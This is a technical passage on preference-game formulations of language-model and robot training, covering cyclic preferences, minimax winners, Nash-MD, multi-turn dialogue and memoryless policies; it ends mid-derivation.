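# Preference games over whole conversations and control trajectories

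## Pairwise preferences, cycles and the game behind them

Preference-based training shifts a model towards outputs that win comparisons. A rater, who may be a person or another model, picks the better of two outputs. Developers use this method when nobody can write down a score for good behaviour but people can recognise it by comparing two samples. The model being trained is a *policy*, which is a rule that assigns probabilities to the possible outputs in a given situation. A language model is a policy because it assigns a probability to every response it could give to a prompt.

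The usual method converts pairwise comparisons into a numerical reward and trains the policy to get a high reward. A smaller line of work skips the reward and trains the policy to win the comparisons directly, which makes training a two-player game. Researchers first formulated this game for single responses, and later for whole conversations and the movements of simulated robots.

Both approaches start from the *preference function*. Write $P(x \succ y)$ for the probability that a randomly chosen rater prefers output $x$ to output $y$. The two probabilities for a pair sum to one, so $P(x \succ y) = 1 - P(y \succ x)$, and any output ties with itself at 1/2. For two policies, $P(\pi \succ \pi')$ is the average of this probability over outputs sampled from each. (Some papers rescale the function to run from −1 to 1, which changes nothing except the constants.)

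### Rewards, and preferences that no reward fits

The reward-based method goes by the name of reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Ye, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model*, break it into three steps: collect comparisons, fit a reward model to them, and optimise the policy against that model. The fitting step normally relies on the Bradley-Terry model, which assumes that every output has a reward $r$ and that

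$$P(x \succ y) = \sigma(r(x) - r(y)), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

A lead of one unit of reward therefore means a win about 73% of the time. The optimisation step maximises the expected reward minus a penalty for diverging from a *reference policy*, usually the model before this training. The penalty is proportional to the KL divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another.

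A reward puts all outputs in a single order from best to worst. A population of raters may have no such order, even when every rater in it has one. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, illustrate this with Condorcet's paradox. Suppose three equally large groups of raters compare answers A, B and C. The first group ranks them A, B, C; the second B, C, A; and the third C, A, B. The first and third groups put A above B, so $P(A \succ B) = 2/3$. The first and second put B above C, and the second and third put C above A, so $P(B \succ C)$ and $P(C \succ A)$ are also 2/3. The population's preferences therefore form a cycle, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A, although no individual rater's preferences do.

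No reward can match these majorities, because it would need $r(A) > r(B) > r(C) > r(A)$. This is true with or without the Bradley-Terry formula, since the argument uses only the order of the rewards. Liu and colleagues also prove the converse, that if no pair ties exactly and there is no cycle, some reward orders the outputs correctly. Bradley-Terry also restricts how strong the preferences can be. If A beats B 90% of the time and B beats C 90% of the time, then under the formula A must beat C almost 99% of the time. If raters prefer A to C only 90% of the time, the formula cannot fit their preferences exactly, even though there is no cycle.

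When preferences form a cycle, a reward model's ranking depends on which outputs it was trained on. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2024) shows that the best Bradley-Terry fit reproduces each output's average win rate against the mix of outputs in the data. If A, B and C are sampled equally often, all three average 1/2 and get the same reward. If half the samples are A, C ranks first with an average of 54%, because C beats A. Training the policy towards C and collecting fresh data from it then produces a fit that favours B, so repeated retraining can move the policy round the cycle. *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Swamy, Dann and colleagues, 2024) reports that policies trained with reward models on cyclic preferences over three options typically ended up on a single option.

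How often real preferences form cycles is less clear. For three options, a simulation by Liu and colleagues found cycles in about 6% of all possible mixtures of rankings. They also prove that the probability of at least one cycle approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of responses grows, if each of three or more raters draws a ranking from a random model in which no response is overwhelmingly better than another. That last condition may not hold for language models, since many of their possible responses are obviously bad. As indirect evidence of cycles, Ye and colleagues note that Bradley-Terry reward models predict human choices only about 70% of the time, but disagreement between raters would also produce that figure. They also trained a reward model and a pairwise preference model from the same base model (Llama 3 8B) on the same data. The pairwise model scored 94.8 against 87.8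 on reasoning comparisons, with little difference on chat and safety. However, a pairwise model reads both answers together, which could help it check a proof even if no one's preferences are cyclic.

### The minimax winner

Without a reward, "best" needs another definition. Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues (2015), in *Contextual Dueling Bandits*, proposed one for problems where a learner only ever sees the outcomes of duels. Two players each choose a policy, the first receives $P(\pi \succ \pi')$ and the second receives the rest. The *minimax winner*, which they named the von Neumann winner, is the policy with the best worst case:

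$$\pi^* \in \arg\max_{\pi} \min_{\pi'} P(\pi \succ \pi').$$

Such a policy always exists if policies may randomise. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, the game has a single value $v$, which is both the win rate the first player can guarantee and the highest win rate the second player must allow. The second player can therefore guarantee a win rate of $1 - v$. Both players have the same options, so they can guarantee the same win rate, which gives $v = 1 - v$ and $v = 1/2$. The minimax winner therefore wins at least half the time against any opponent. When both players use it, neither can gain by switching, so they are in a Nash equilibrium.

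For the three groups of raters the whole game fits in a small table of win probabilities.

| Policy | against A | against B | against C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| always A | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| always B | 1/3 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| always C | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| one third each | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

A policy that always chooses A loses to C two times in three, and each of the other fixed policies loses to one of the alternatives at the same rate. The even mixture of A, B and C wins half the time against any policy. Against A, for instance, it scores $(1/2 + 1/3 + 2/3)/3 = 1/2$.

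When the margins in a three-option cycle are unequal, the winner's probabilities are unequal too. Each option's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two. If A's lead over B grows, the winner's probability of choosing C rises, because C beats A. These probabilities change smoothly. Munos and colleagues vary the sizes of three groups slightly around equality and find that the winner's probabilities shift by a correspondingly small amount, while the reward-maximising policy jumps from one option to another.

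The minimax winner can be a single response even when the preferences contain a cycle. Liu and colleagues give a four-option example in which three options form a cycle and the fourth beats each of them narrowly, with 51 to 53% of the vote, so the minimax winner is the fourth option alone. In general (again barring exact ties), the winner is a single response if and only if some response beats every other. Where a reward explains the preferences and nothing restricts the choice of policy, solving the game and maximising the reward give the same best policy, so it is cycles among the top candidates that can make the game worth using.

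*Exploitability* measures how far a policy falls short of the minimax winner. It is the best opponent's win rate minus an even result:

$$\max_{\pi'} P(\pi' \succ \pi) - \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

The even mixture above has exploitability zero, and "always A" has 1/6. Papers measure exploitability differently. Ye and colleagues bound one player's shortfall and note that the duality gap, a common alternative that adds both players' shortfalls, is then at most twice as large. With three options, anyone can find the best opponent by trying each one, but nobody can search every possible response for a language model. A win rate against a few rival models therefore gives only a lower bound on exploitability.

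### The average policy and the last one

A natural way to look for the winner is to let a policy play against itself and reinforce what wins. The standard update, a form of *mirror descent*, multiplies each output's probability by the exponential of its win rate against the current policy $\pi_t$ and then renormalises:

$$\pi_{t+1}(y) \propto \pi_t(y)\, \exp\big(\eta\, P(y \succ \pi_t)\big),$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. This is a no-regret algorithm: with suitable step sizes, its average payoff over many rounds falls behind that of the best fixed choice by an amount that shrinks to zero. Swamy and colleagues prove that if a single policy plays itself in this way, the average of all the policies it passes through approaches a minimax winner.

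The individual policies may do nothing of the sort. In the three-option cycle they get worse. Let $u$ be the even mixture. One update changes the KL divergence from $u$ to the current policy by

$$\log \sum_y \pi_t(y)\, e^{\eta P(y \succ \pi_t)} \; - \; \eta\, P(u \succ \pi_t).$$

The second term is $\eta/2$, because $u$ ties with everything. The first is at least $\eta/2$ by Jensen's inequality, because $\pi_t$ ties with itself. So the distance to the winner never shrinks, and a policy that starts anywhere else, with some probability on every option, moves outwards, favouring A for a while, then C, then B. *Stochastic Multiplicative Weights Updates in Zero-Sum Games* (2021) reports that in such games, play under a randomised version of this update ends up concentrated around deterministic choices, the opposite of the equilibrium strategy.

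Theorists call these two properties average-iterate and last-iterate convergence. The distinction matters in practice for large networks, because to deploy the average policy, a developer would have to keep every checkpoint and draw one at random for each response. Averaging the network weights gives a different policy. *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (2025) calls storing all the past models impractical and therefore treats last-iterate guarantees as crucial. "Optimistic" versions of the update, which anticipate the opponent's next move, do converge in the last iterate in some settings, but their speed can depend heavily on the game. According to *On Separation Between Best-Iterate, Random-Iterate, and Last-Iterate Convergence of Learning in Games* (2025), optimistic multiplicative weights has no last-iterate rate that holds uniformly across games.

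### Nash-MD and the regularised game

Munos and colleagues get a last-iterate guarantee by changing the game. They charge each player for moving away from the reference policy $\mu$:

$$P_\tau(\pi \succ \pi') = P(\pi \succ \pi') - \tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi, \mu) + \tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi', \mu).$$

Such a penalty is useful mainly because a learned preference model is most reliable on outputs like those in its training data. The penalty also ensures that the penalised game has exactly one equilibrium, $\pi^*_\tau$. When $\tau$ is large, this equilibrium is close to the reference policy whatever the raters think.

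Their algorithm, Nash-MD, repeats two operations. It first pulls the current policy part of the way back to the reference, by a geometric mixture:

$$\pi_t^\mu(y) \propto \pi_t(y)^{1-\eta\tau}\, \mu(y)^{\eta\tau}.$$

It then takes a mirror-descent step from that mixture, with the mixture as the opponent too:

$$\pi_{t+1}(y) \propto \pi_t^\mu(y)\, \exp\big(\eta\, P(y \succ \pi_t^\mu)\big).$$

The proof follows the distance from the equilibrium to the current policy. After one round,

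$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*_\tau, \pi_{t+1}) \le (1-\eta\tau)\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*_\tau, \pi_t) + \eta\big[\tfrac12 - P_\tau(\pi^*_\tau \succ \pi_t^\mu)\big] + 2\eta^2.$$

The bracket is never positive, since the equilibrium scores at least 1/2 against anything. Each round therefore multiplies the distance by at most $1 - \eta\tau$, plus a small error. With a suitably shrinking step size, the distance after $T$ rounds is at most $8/(\tau^2(T+1))$. Without the penalty there is no contraction, which is why the plain update could drift outwards. With a weak penalty the bound falls slowly, and at $\tau = 0.1$ it takes about 8,000 rounds to reach 0.1.

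The theorem covers a policy stored as a table of probabilities. For language models, Munos and colleagues sample one response from the current policy and one from an approximate mixture of that policy and the reference, and use the win probability minus 1/2, with a penalty term, as the training signal. They mix the two models' predictions one token at a time, which does not give the same distribution as mixing over complete responses, and they do not analyse the difference. On a summarisation task with a large language model as judge, the version with a little of the reference mixed in (12.5%) beat pure self-play 59% of the time and a reward-trained baseline 60% of the time. A policy trained only to beat the starting model beat it 94% of the time but won only 15% of its comparisons with the reward-trained baseline. This is not clear evidence that training must account for every opponent,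 because the self-play policy did better even against the starting model, beating it 98% of the time. Munos and colleagues left the settings largely untuned and therefore do not claim to rank the methods.

Under the penalty, expected reward and win rate can rank policies differently even when preferences obey Bradley-Terry exactly. Munos and colleagues give an example with three outputs in which the policy must keep two of the probabilities in a fixed ratio, as a strong penalty would approximately require. Among the permitted policies, the one with the highest expected reward loses narrowly (49 to 50) to another. A difference between game-trained and reward-trained models therefore does not prove that preferences are cyclic.

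### States, turns and values

The discussion so far concerns one response to one prompt. Longer interactions need the vocabulary of sequential decision-making, which *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (Shani, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) applies to dialogue. Suppose the first *state* is a user's message that a laptop will not charge. The assistant's first *action* is to ask whether the charger's light is on, and the user answers that it is off. The assistant suggests another socket, and the light comes on but the battery stays flat. The assistant then advises waiting twenty minutes, and the user reports that the laptop works.

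A *turn* is one response and the reply to it, and the *horizon* $H$ is the number of turns, here three. The state before each action is the whole transcript so far, and the finished transcript is the *trajectory*. The policy generates the assistant's responses. The environment generates the user's replies through transition probabilities that the assistant influences but does not control. A single response to a prompt is the special case $H = 1$.

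A *Markovian* policy chooses its action from the current state alone. In dialogue this loses no information, because the state contains the whole conversation so far. But a simulated robot's state may list only the positions and speeds of its joints at one instant, so a Markovian policy can't take into account how the robot reached that state.

When there is a reward, the *value* of a state is the total reward the policy can expect from that state onwards. The *Q-function* gives the same expectation for a given next action. Suppose the reward is 1 if the laptop ends up charging and 0 otherwise. Opening with a question leads to a repair 80% of the time, opening with a guess does so 50% of the time, and the policy does each equally often. The first state then has a value of 0.65, while the question has a Q-value of 0.8 and the guess 0.5. Reinforcement learning raises the probability of the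 question because its Q-value exceeds the state's value, even though asking it doesn't itself fix the laptop. This calculation requires a number at the end of the conversation, but a rater who compares two finished transcripts says only which is better.

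## The game when each move is a whole conversation or trajectory

A preference between two finished transcripts is enough to define a game. Suppose two assistants each receive the earlier message about a laptop that will not charge. One asks about the charger's light, as before. The other recommends a new battery, and the user replies that the battery is only a month old. Neither assistant sees the other's conversation. When both conversations have ended, a rater reads the two transcripts and picks the better one.

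Let $\xi$ be the trajectory that policy $\pi$ produces from a prompt $c$, including the user's replies, and let $\xi'$ be the trajectory that $\pi'$ produces from the same prompt in a separate run. The first player's payoff is

$$P(\pi \succ \pi') = \mathbb{E}_{c}\; \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim \pi,\ \xi' \sim \pi'}\big[P(\xi \succ \xi' \mid c)\big],$$

and the minimax winner keeps its earlier definition. Shani and colleagues define the preference on final states, which in dialogue are complete transcripts. Wang, Liu and Jin (2023), in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, define it on full trajectories, which also suits robots. The common prompt matters because otherwise a policy could win by drawing an easier question. Single-response work keeps the same rule, as in *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (2026). Since a policy can read the prompt, each prompt has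 its own game, and the formulas below leave $c$ out.

### Separate copies and shared states

Wang and colleagues describe the set-up as two independent copies of one environment. If $s$ and $a$ are the state and action in the first copy, and $s'$ and $a'$ those in the second, the transition probabilities multiply:

$$p(s_{h+1}, s'_{h+1} \mid s_h, a_h, s'_h, a'_h) = p(s_{h+1} \mid s_h, a_h)\; p(s'_{h+1} \mid s'_h, a'_h).$$

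The two conversations do not affect each other and are linked only by the rater's comparison. The user is part of the environment and has no payoff in the game, so the minimax guarantee applies to rival assistants facing the same kind of user. It offers no special protection against users who try to trick the assistant, except to the extent that such users are already among the people it talks to. For an agent that calls software tools, the tools' outputs take the place of the user's replies, and for a robot the laws of physics do.

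With separate copies, finding the best reply to a fixed opponent $\pi'$ is ordinary reinforcement learning, because every trajectory $\xi$ has a definite reward, its win rate $P(\xi \succ \pi')$. The reward changes only when the opponent does. Wang and colleagues use this for preferences that depend only on final states. They run one learning algorithm in each copy and give the winner a reward of 1 and the loser 0 at the end, with no reward for earlier steps. If the algorithm has vanishing average regret against rewards that change from episode to episode, the two learners find an approximate minimax winner.

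Chess is different, because each move changes the board on which the other player must reply. Games in which both players act on a shared state are the standard kind of *Markov game*. In *Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games with KL Regularization*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) study such games, where the next state depends on both players' actions and a reward arrives at every step. They prove that with a KL penalty, the duality gap of a policy learned from $n$ recorded games shrinks roughly as $1/n$, where earlier results gave $1/\sqrt{n}$.

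Two conversations can be modelled as a game with a shared state by treating the pair of transcripts so far as that state. But each player could then read the other's transcript and adapt to it, whereas a deployed assistant has no rival transcript to read. Wang and colleagues therefore restrict each player to the history of its own conversation. In *Multi-Step Alignment as Markov Games*, Wu, Viano and colleagues (2025) call their game partially observable for the same reason. Its payoff adds up comparisons made at every turn. The method of Chen and colleagues works back from the last step and solves a small game at each shared state, so its guarantee does not carry over directly to pairs of conversations.

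In dialogue research, "self-play" can also mean that one language model speaks every part in a single conversation. Jiang, Shi and colleagues (2026) do this in *One Model, All Roles*, for instance with a buyer and a seller haggling over a vehicle. All the participants see the same history and respond to one another. At the end a judge model scores each participant, and that score is the participant's reward. The participants' goals may conflict or coincide, and the judge does not compare two transcripts. Because the participants determine the outcome together, Jiang and colleagues could not treat the participants' results as independent samples, which the usual method of normalising rewards within a group requires. In the preference game, two runs of the same policy from the same prompt are independent. The trained model also never writes the user's lines, so the user's behaviour stays the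 same while the policy changes.

### Why a solution exists

A policy's effect on the payoff comes entirely through the trajectories it produces. Write $d_\pi(\xi)$ for the probability that $\pi$, together with the environment, produces $\xi$. Then

$$P(\pi \succ \pi') = \sum_{\xi, \xi'} d_\pi(\xi)\, P(\xi \succ \xi')\, d_{\pi'}(\xi').$$

This payoff is linear in $d_\pi$ and $d_{\pi'}$ separately, just as the payoff for single responses was linear in each player's probabilities. It is not linear in the policy's turn-by-turn probabilities, since $d_\pi(\xi)$ contains a product of them. The minimax theorem also requires the set of available distributions to be convex, meaning that any mixture of two policies' trajectory distributions is itself the trajectory distribution of some policy.

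To average two policies over whole conversations, the assistant should toss a coin once, at the start, and follow the chosen policy throughout. Suppose one policy always writes formally and the other always writes informally. If the assistant tossed the coin at every turn of a two-turn conversation, half of its transcripts would switch style midway, which neither policy would ever do. A policy that can see the history can reproduce the single toss without storing the result, by choosing its first style at random and then sticking to it.

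The same trick works for any two policies. Shani and colleagues construct a policy that matches a mixture with weight $\lambda$ on $\pi_1$ and $1-\lambda$ on $\pi_2$:

$$\pi_\lambda(a \mid s) = \frac{\lambda\,\rho_1(s)\,\pi_1(a \mid s) + (1-\lambda)\,\rho_2(s)\,\pi_2(a \mid s)}{\lambda\,\rho_1(s) + (1-\lambda)\,\rho_2(s)},$$

where $\rho_i(s)$ is the probability that $\pi_i$ reaches state $s$. At each point the mixture leans towards whichever policy was more likely to have got there. Suppose $\pi_1$ writes formally 90% of the time at each turn, $\pi_2$ does so 10% of the time, and the weights are equal. After one formal response, the weight on $\pi_1$ is 0.9, so the next response is formal with probability $0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.82$. Two formal responses in a row then have probability $0.5 \times 0.82 = 0.41$, which is the average of $0.81$ and $0.01$, as it should be.

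With a finite horizon and a limit on the length of each response, there are finitely many trajectories, and the set of distributions over them is convex, closed and bounded. The minimax theorem then applies, and the value is 1/2 by the same symmetry as for single responses. Swamy and colleagues reach the same result by assuming that the set of policies is convex and compact. This assumption can fail. Policies without memory need not form a convex set, because such a policy may be unable to keep its later choices consistent with its first, and neither need the policies that a neural network of fixed size can represent. In such a restricted class, there may be no policy that wins at least half the time against every other.

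The KL penalty extends too. Shani and colleagues show that the divergence between two policies' trajectory distributions is the expected sum of their divergences at each turn,

$$\mathrm{KL}(d_\pi, d_\mu) = \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim \pi}\Big[\sum_{h=1}^{H} \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s_h),\, \mu(\cdot \mid s_h)\big)\Big].$$

The user's reply probabilities are the same under both policies, so they cancel and a developer can compute the penalty without knowing them. The penalised payoff is no longer linear, but the penalty for the mixture $\pi_\lambda$ is at most the weighted average of the penalties for its two components, which is enough for a more general minimax theorem to apply. The penalised game again has exactly one equilibrium.

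The penalty limits how far that equilibrium can move from the reference policy. Its win rate against the reference, minus its penalty, is at least 1/2, and a win rate cannot exceed 1, so the penalty is at most 1/2. With penalty weight $\tau$, the divergence over the whole conversation is therefore at most $1/(2\tau)$, however many turns there are. At $\tau = 0.1$ the limit is 5 for a single response and also for a ten-turn conversation, where it allows an average of only 0.5 per turn. If a developer reuses a penalty weight tuned on single responses, the policy may hardly change at any one turn.

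### Luck in the environment

For single responses, the game and reward maximisation lead to the same policy whenever a reward explains the preferences. Swamy and colleagues state this for trajectories as well, but Wang and colleagues add the condition that the environment is deterministic, and the condition matters. Suppose a cautious opening always leads to a transcript with a reward of 1. A bold opening leads to a reward of 10 one time in five and otherwise to 0, so its expected reward is 2. Under Bradley-Terry, the cautious opening beats the bold one with probability

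$$0.8 \times \sigma(1) + 0.2 \times \sigma(-9) \approx 0.58.$$

The reward-maximising policy is bold and the minimax winner is cautious. A win counts the same whether the margin is one point or ten.

Random replies can create a cycle in win rates even when the rater's preferences have none. For example, three openings might each lead to one of three equally likely rewards: 2, 4 or 9 for the first; 1, 6 or 8 for the second; and 3, 5 or 7 for the third. A rater who always picks the transcript with the higher reward prefers the first opening to the second in five of nine pairings, the second to the third in five of nine, and the third to the first in five of nine. The minimax winner mixes all three equally, even though the rater judges every pair by the same reward. A reward maximiser would be indifferent between the openings, since each has an expected reward of 5. A cycle in win rates between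 dialogue policies is therefore weak evidence that people's preferences are cyclic.

### A clarifying question

The simplest way to apply single-response methods to dialogue is to treat each turn as a separate game, in which raters compare two possible next responses. For example, an assistant might either answer an ambiguous request immediately or ask a clarifying question. Raters might prefer the immediate answer with probability 0.9 when they see only the first turn, but prefer the conversation that began with the question with probability 0.8 when they see both conversations in full.

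Let $q$ be the probability that the first player asks, and $q'$ the probability that the second does, with the rest of the conversation held fixed. Two players who make the same choice tie. The first player's payoffs in the two games are

$$\text{turn by turn: } \tfrac12 - 0.4\,(q - q'), \qquad \text{whole conversation: } \tfrac12 + 0.3\,(q - q').$$

The minimax winner never asks in the turn-by-turn game, where asking less always helps, but always asks in the conversation game, where asking more always helps. The turn-by-turn winner is the worst possible policy in the conversation game, with an exploitability of 0.3, and loses 80% of the time to a policy that asks. Better optimisation or more raters would not fix this, because the solution to the turn-by-turn game is itself wrong.

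The 0.8 depends on what the assistant does after asking. Suppose the transcript with the question wins 90% of the time if the assistant uses the reply well, and 10% of the time if it doesn't. An overall win rate of 80% then means that the assistant uses the reply well seven times in eight. An assistant that uses it well less than half the time would do better to answer immediately. Early in training, a policy might therefore learn to stop asking before it learns to use the replies well, even if its raters see whole conversations.

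Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, suspect that something like this happens in practice. Annotators usually rank candidate replies by the next turn alone, which may favour a complete but presumptuous answer over a clarifying question. The paper does not measure this bias, but it tests a different way of labelling. A simulated user replies to the clarifying question, the model then answers, and the label depends on whether that final answer matches what the user wanted. Ties go to the direct answer, to discourage needless questions.

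On a test set of 1,960 factual questions, of which 1,172 were ambiguous, training on these labels improved F1 by 4 to 5% over standard labels for three base models. F1 rewards a system both for giving correct answers and for covering the answers that different users expected. In a separate experiment, accuracy in deciding whether to ask improved by 3%. The users were simulated, and both the new labels and the test reward matching the reference answers. So the experiment shows that a label based on the outcome can teach a model to ask, but it is weaker evidence that real users prefer the resulting conversations.

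Asking a clarifying question can also make randomisation unnecessary. If a request has three equally common meanings, each direct answer satisfies a third of users, and any two direct answers tie across the population. A question followed by the right answer satisfies everyone. Even if users prefer a direct answer that matches their meaning because it is quicker, the other two thirds prefer the question, so asking beats every direct answer and is the minimax winner.

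### When the two games agree

With one decision between two options, the turn-by-turn game and the conversation game agree if both probabilities fall on the same side of 1/2. Over several turns, they are guaranteed to agree when the turns are unrelated. Suppose a user asks a fixed list of unrelated trivia questions, and raters judge the transcript by adding up the quality of the answers. The assistant's answers do not affect later questions, so choosing the best answer each time also gives the best transcript. This fails in a negotiation. Shani and colleagues mention a seller whose opening price looks too high on its own but makes sense as part of a strategy.

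One remedy is to have raters judge, at each turn, where a response will lead. This works if the environment is deterministic and the raters' preferences over transcripts follow a single order, because the assistant can reason back from the end and reach the best transcript. If preferences are cyclic, it can fail even when the raters foresee everything correctly. Suppose A, B and C are now transcripts, with the same three groups of raters as before, so that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with probability 2/3. The assistant can answer immediately, which produces A, or ask a clarifying question, which leads to a second turn where it can finish with either B or C.

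Raters at the second turn prefer B to C. Raters at the first turn, knowing that a question will lead to B, prefer the immediate answer, A. Turn-by-turn comparison therefore always settles on A, which loses two times in three to a policy that asks and finishes with C. The solution of the conversation game answers immediately a third of the time, and otherwise asks and then picks B or C with equal probability. The comparison at the second turn went wrong because it left out A, which the assistant could no longer reach but a rival could still produce. Turn-level preferences cover only alternatives that share the same conversation so far, which Shani and colleagues give as one reason to compare whole conversations.

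### One response as a trajectory of tokens

A language model writes a response one *token* at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of one. If each token counts as an action, a single response is a trajectory. The state is the prompt plus the tokens so far, the environment only appends the newest token, and the horizon is the length of the response. Shani et al. and Wu et al. both include this as a special case. Wu et al. also consider mathematical reasoning, where each action is one reasoning step.

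Treating each token as an action, rather than the whole response, leaves the payoff and the minimax winner unchanged, because the probability of a response is the product of its token probabilities. But an algorithm can now assign credit to individual tokens. No user replies between tokens, so the luck in the previous examples is absent, and a reward that explains the preferences does lead to the same policy as the game. Comparing at every step, however, would require raters to judge whether a response should begin with "The" or "A", which they could hardly do without seeing the rest.

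Diffusion image generators also build one output in many steps, by removing noise from a random starting image. *Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026) applies the preference game to pairs of denoising trajectories generated for the same text prompt. In the ideal update, the change in the two trajectories' relative log-probability would match the difference between their win rates against the previous policy. Estimating those win rates would take many extra samples, so the training loss uses only which of the two trajectories a single verdict favors, and applies that verdict to one denoising step at a time.

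## When a rater's verdict depends on the path taken

A rater who compares two whole trajectories can consider how the steps in each one fit together. For example, two statements in a conversation may each be fine alone but contradict each other, and a rater who notices will mark the transcript down. Such a preference is *non-Markovian*, because no set of scores for single steps adds up to the verdict.

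For an exact definition, fix a rival trajectory $\xi'$. A preference is Markovian if, for every rival, there are scores $r_h$ and a non-decreasing function $g$ such that

$$P(\xi \succ \xi') = g\Big(\sum_{h=1}^{H} r_h(s_h, a_h)\Big),$$

and non-Markovian otherwise. Both $g$ and the scores may change with the rival, so a Markovian preference can still be cyclic. Whether preferences form a cycle and whether they depend on the path are separate questions, and all four combinations occur.

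| | Scores for single steps suffice | The path matters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One ranking fits | The robot that collects more reward over the episode wins | The robot that collects more reward wins, unless it collects too much in the last quarter |
| Preferences form a cycle | Only the robot's stopping place counts, and each direction loses to the next one round the circle | An agent plays rock, paper, scissors twice, and the rater checks whether its choices match |

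The three robot cases come from simulated control tasks in a paper by Swamy and colleagues. The limit on late reward makes the path matter because one more unit of reward near the end helps a robot still under the limit but ruins the trajectory of one that has reached it. In the task about stopping places, a four-legged robot walks on a plane, and each end point loses to any other in the 45-degree slice ahead of it, so a chain of wins leads all the way around the circle.

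A policy may need memory when a rater's verdict depends on the path taken, whereas cyclic preferences are a reason to randomise. If a single ranking of trajectories still fits the path-dependent verdicts, a reward model that takes the whole trajectory as input can represent them without a game.

### What the state leaves out

Some verdicts depend only on the final state. Wang and colleagues mention a robot that cleans a kitchen and a rater who looks at the kitchen afterwards. Suppose the rater also minds if the robot left the tap running while it worked. Two equally clean kitchens can then get different verdicts. The final state no longer determines the verdict unless it includes the water meter reading, so path dependence depends partly on what counts as part of the state.

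In dialogue, the final state is usually the full transcript, so it contains the whole path and the distinction disappears. The same is true of any task if the state records the entire history, but the number of states then grows exponentially with the number of steps. With 10 basic states, 5 actions and 10 steps, there are about $2 \times 10^{16}$ possible histories.

A language model loses this advantage when a conversation outgrows its context window and the software drops the oldest turns or replaces them with a summary. Suppose the user mentions a nut allergy in the second turn, the software has dropped that turn by the thirtieth, and the assistant then recommends a peanut sauce. A rater with the full transcript will object, but nothing in the assistant's current state shows the mistake. The user also remembers the allergy, so the user's replies depend on text that is no longer in the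 assistant's context. One line about the allergy in the summary would be enough to prevent this.

Memory can matter even when the rater just adds up rewards, because the outcome depends on who has the higher total, not on the margin. Suppose the rival always collects 2.5. The agent first receives 0 or 2 with equal probability, then chooses between a safe 1 and a gamble that pays 3 with probability one in four and 0 otherwise. An agent that remembers its total plays safe after a 2 and gambles after a 0, winning $(1 + 0.25)/2 = 62.5\%$ of the time. An agent that can't see its total can win at most 50% of the time, by always playing safe. The preference is Markovian by the definition above, but the agent needs the running total in its state to play well.

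### Rock, paper, scissors, twice

An agent chooses rock, paper or scissors twice. At the second step, it knows the step number but cannot see its first choice. A rater compares the agent's two choices with a rival's. A matched pair, such as rock-rock, always beats an unmatched one, and two unmatched pairs tie. Matched pairs follow the usual rules, so rock-rock beats scissors-scissors, scissors-scissors beats paper-paper, and paper-paper beats rock-rock.

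An agent with memory can make its first choice uniformly at random and then repeat it, which produces each matched pair a third of the time. Against a fixed matched pair, this policy ties, wins or loses with equal probability, so its win rate is $(1/2 + 1 + 0)/3 = 1/2$. It always beats an unmatched pair. Its win rate is therefore at least one half against any rival, which makes it a minimax winner.

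Without memory the two choices are independent. If the agent chooses uniformly at each step, any particular matched pair comes up one time in nine. Against a rival who always plays rock-rock, it wins with paper-paper, ties with rock-rock and loses with everything else:

$$\tfrac19 \times 1 + \tfrac19 \times \tfrac12 = \tfrac16.$$

Changing the probabilities barely helps. The highest win rate a memoryless agent can guarantee is $3 - 2\sqrt{2}$, or about 17.2%, which it gets by playing rock about 41% of the time and paper about 59% at both steps. The rival who always plays rock-rock is also memoryless, so even if every player is memoryless, no policy wins at least half the time against all the others, and the game restricted to such policies has no equilibrium.

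This example contradicts a claim in Swamy and colleagues. They define a policy as a rule that maps states to action probabilities, and assume that the set of permitted policies is convex. They conclude that any lottery over policies can be replaced by a single policy whose trajectory probabilities are the weighted average of the originals. Suppose a lottery draws "always rock", "always paper" or "always scissors" with equal chances and follows the chosen policy for both steps. All three policies are memoryless, and the lottery guarantees one half. But it plays each matched pair with probability one third and never plays an unmatched pair, which no single memoryless policy can do.

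Averaging the three policies' action probabilities at each step gives the memoryless policy that chooses uniformly and independently at each step, which wins only a sixth of the time against a fixed matched pair. The set of memoryless policies is convex when one averages action probabilities, but the claim needs it to be convex when one averages trajectory probabilities.

The paper's main results still hold. Its convergence theorem is about the lottery itself, so it does not need the collapse. The theoretical version of the algorithm also switches to policies that depend on the whole history, and for these the collapse is valid, as the earlier formula from Shani and colleagues shows. The appendix argues for convexity on the grounds that the action probabilities at each history form a convex set, but that argument would also apply to memoryless policies, so it can't be enough. The practical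 version trains policies that depend only on the current state and returns one of them, so the guarantee does not cover it when the verdict depends on the path.

If the agent's second state showed its first choice, a memoryless policy could copy it. An assistant with a shortened context can do something similar by noting its earlier choices in the summary, such as the units or tone it adopted at the start.

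### Learning from final states

Wang and colleagues give different methods for verdicts on final states and on whole paths. For final states, they use *adversarial decision processes*, tasks in which the transition probabilities are fixed but an opponent may change the rewards in every episode. In the set-up described earlier, each learner's opponent is the other learner, and the winner gets a reward of 1 at the end.

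The proof adds up the learners' regrets. Suppose that after $K$ episodes each learner's total reward is at most $\beta K^{1-c}$ below that of the best fixed policy, for some constants $\beta$ and $c$. The learners' win rates sum to one in every episode and cancel out of the sum, which leaves

$$\max_{\pi} P(\pi \succ \bar\pi_2) - \min_{\pi'} P(\bar\pi_1 \succ \pi') \le \frac{2\beta}{K^{c}},$$

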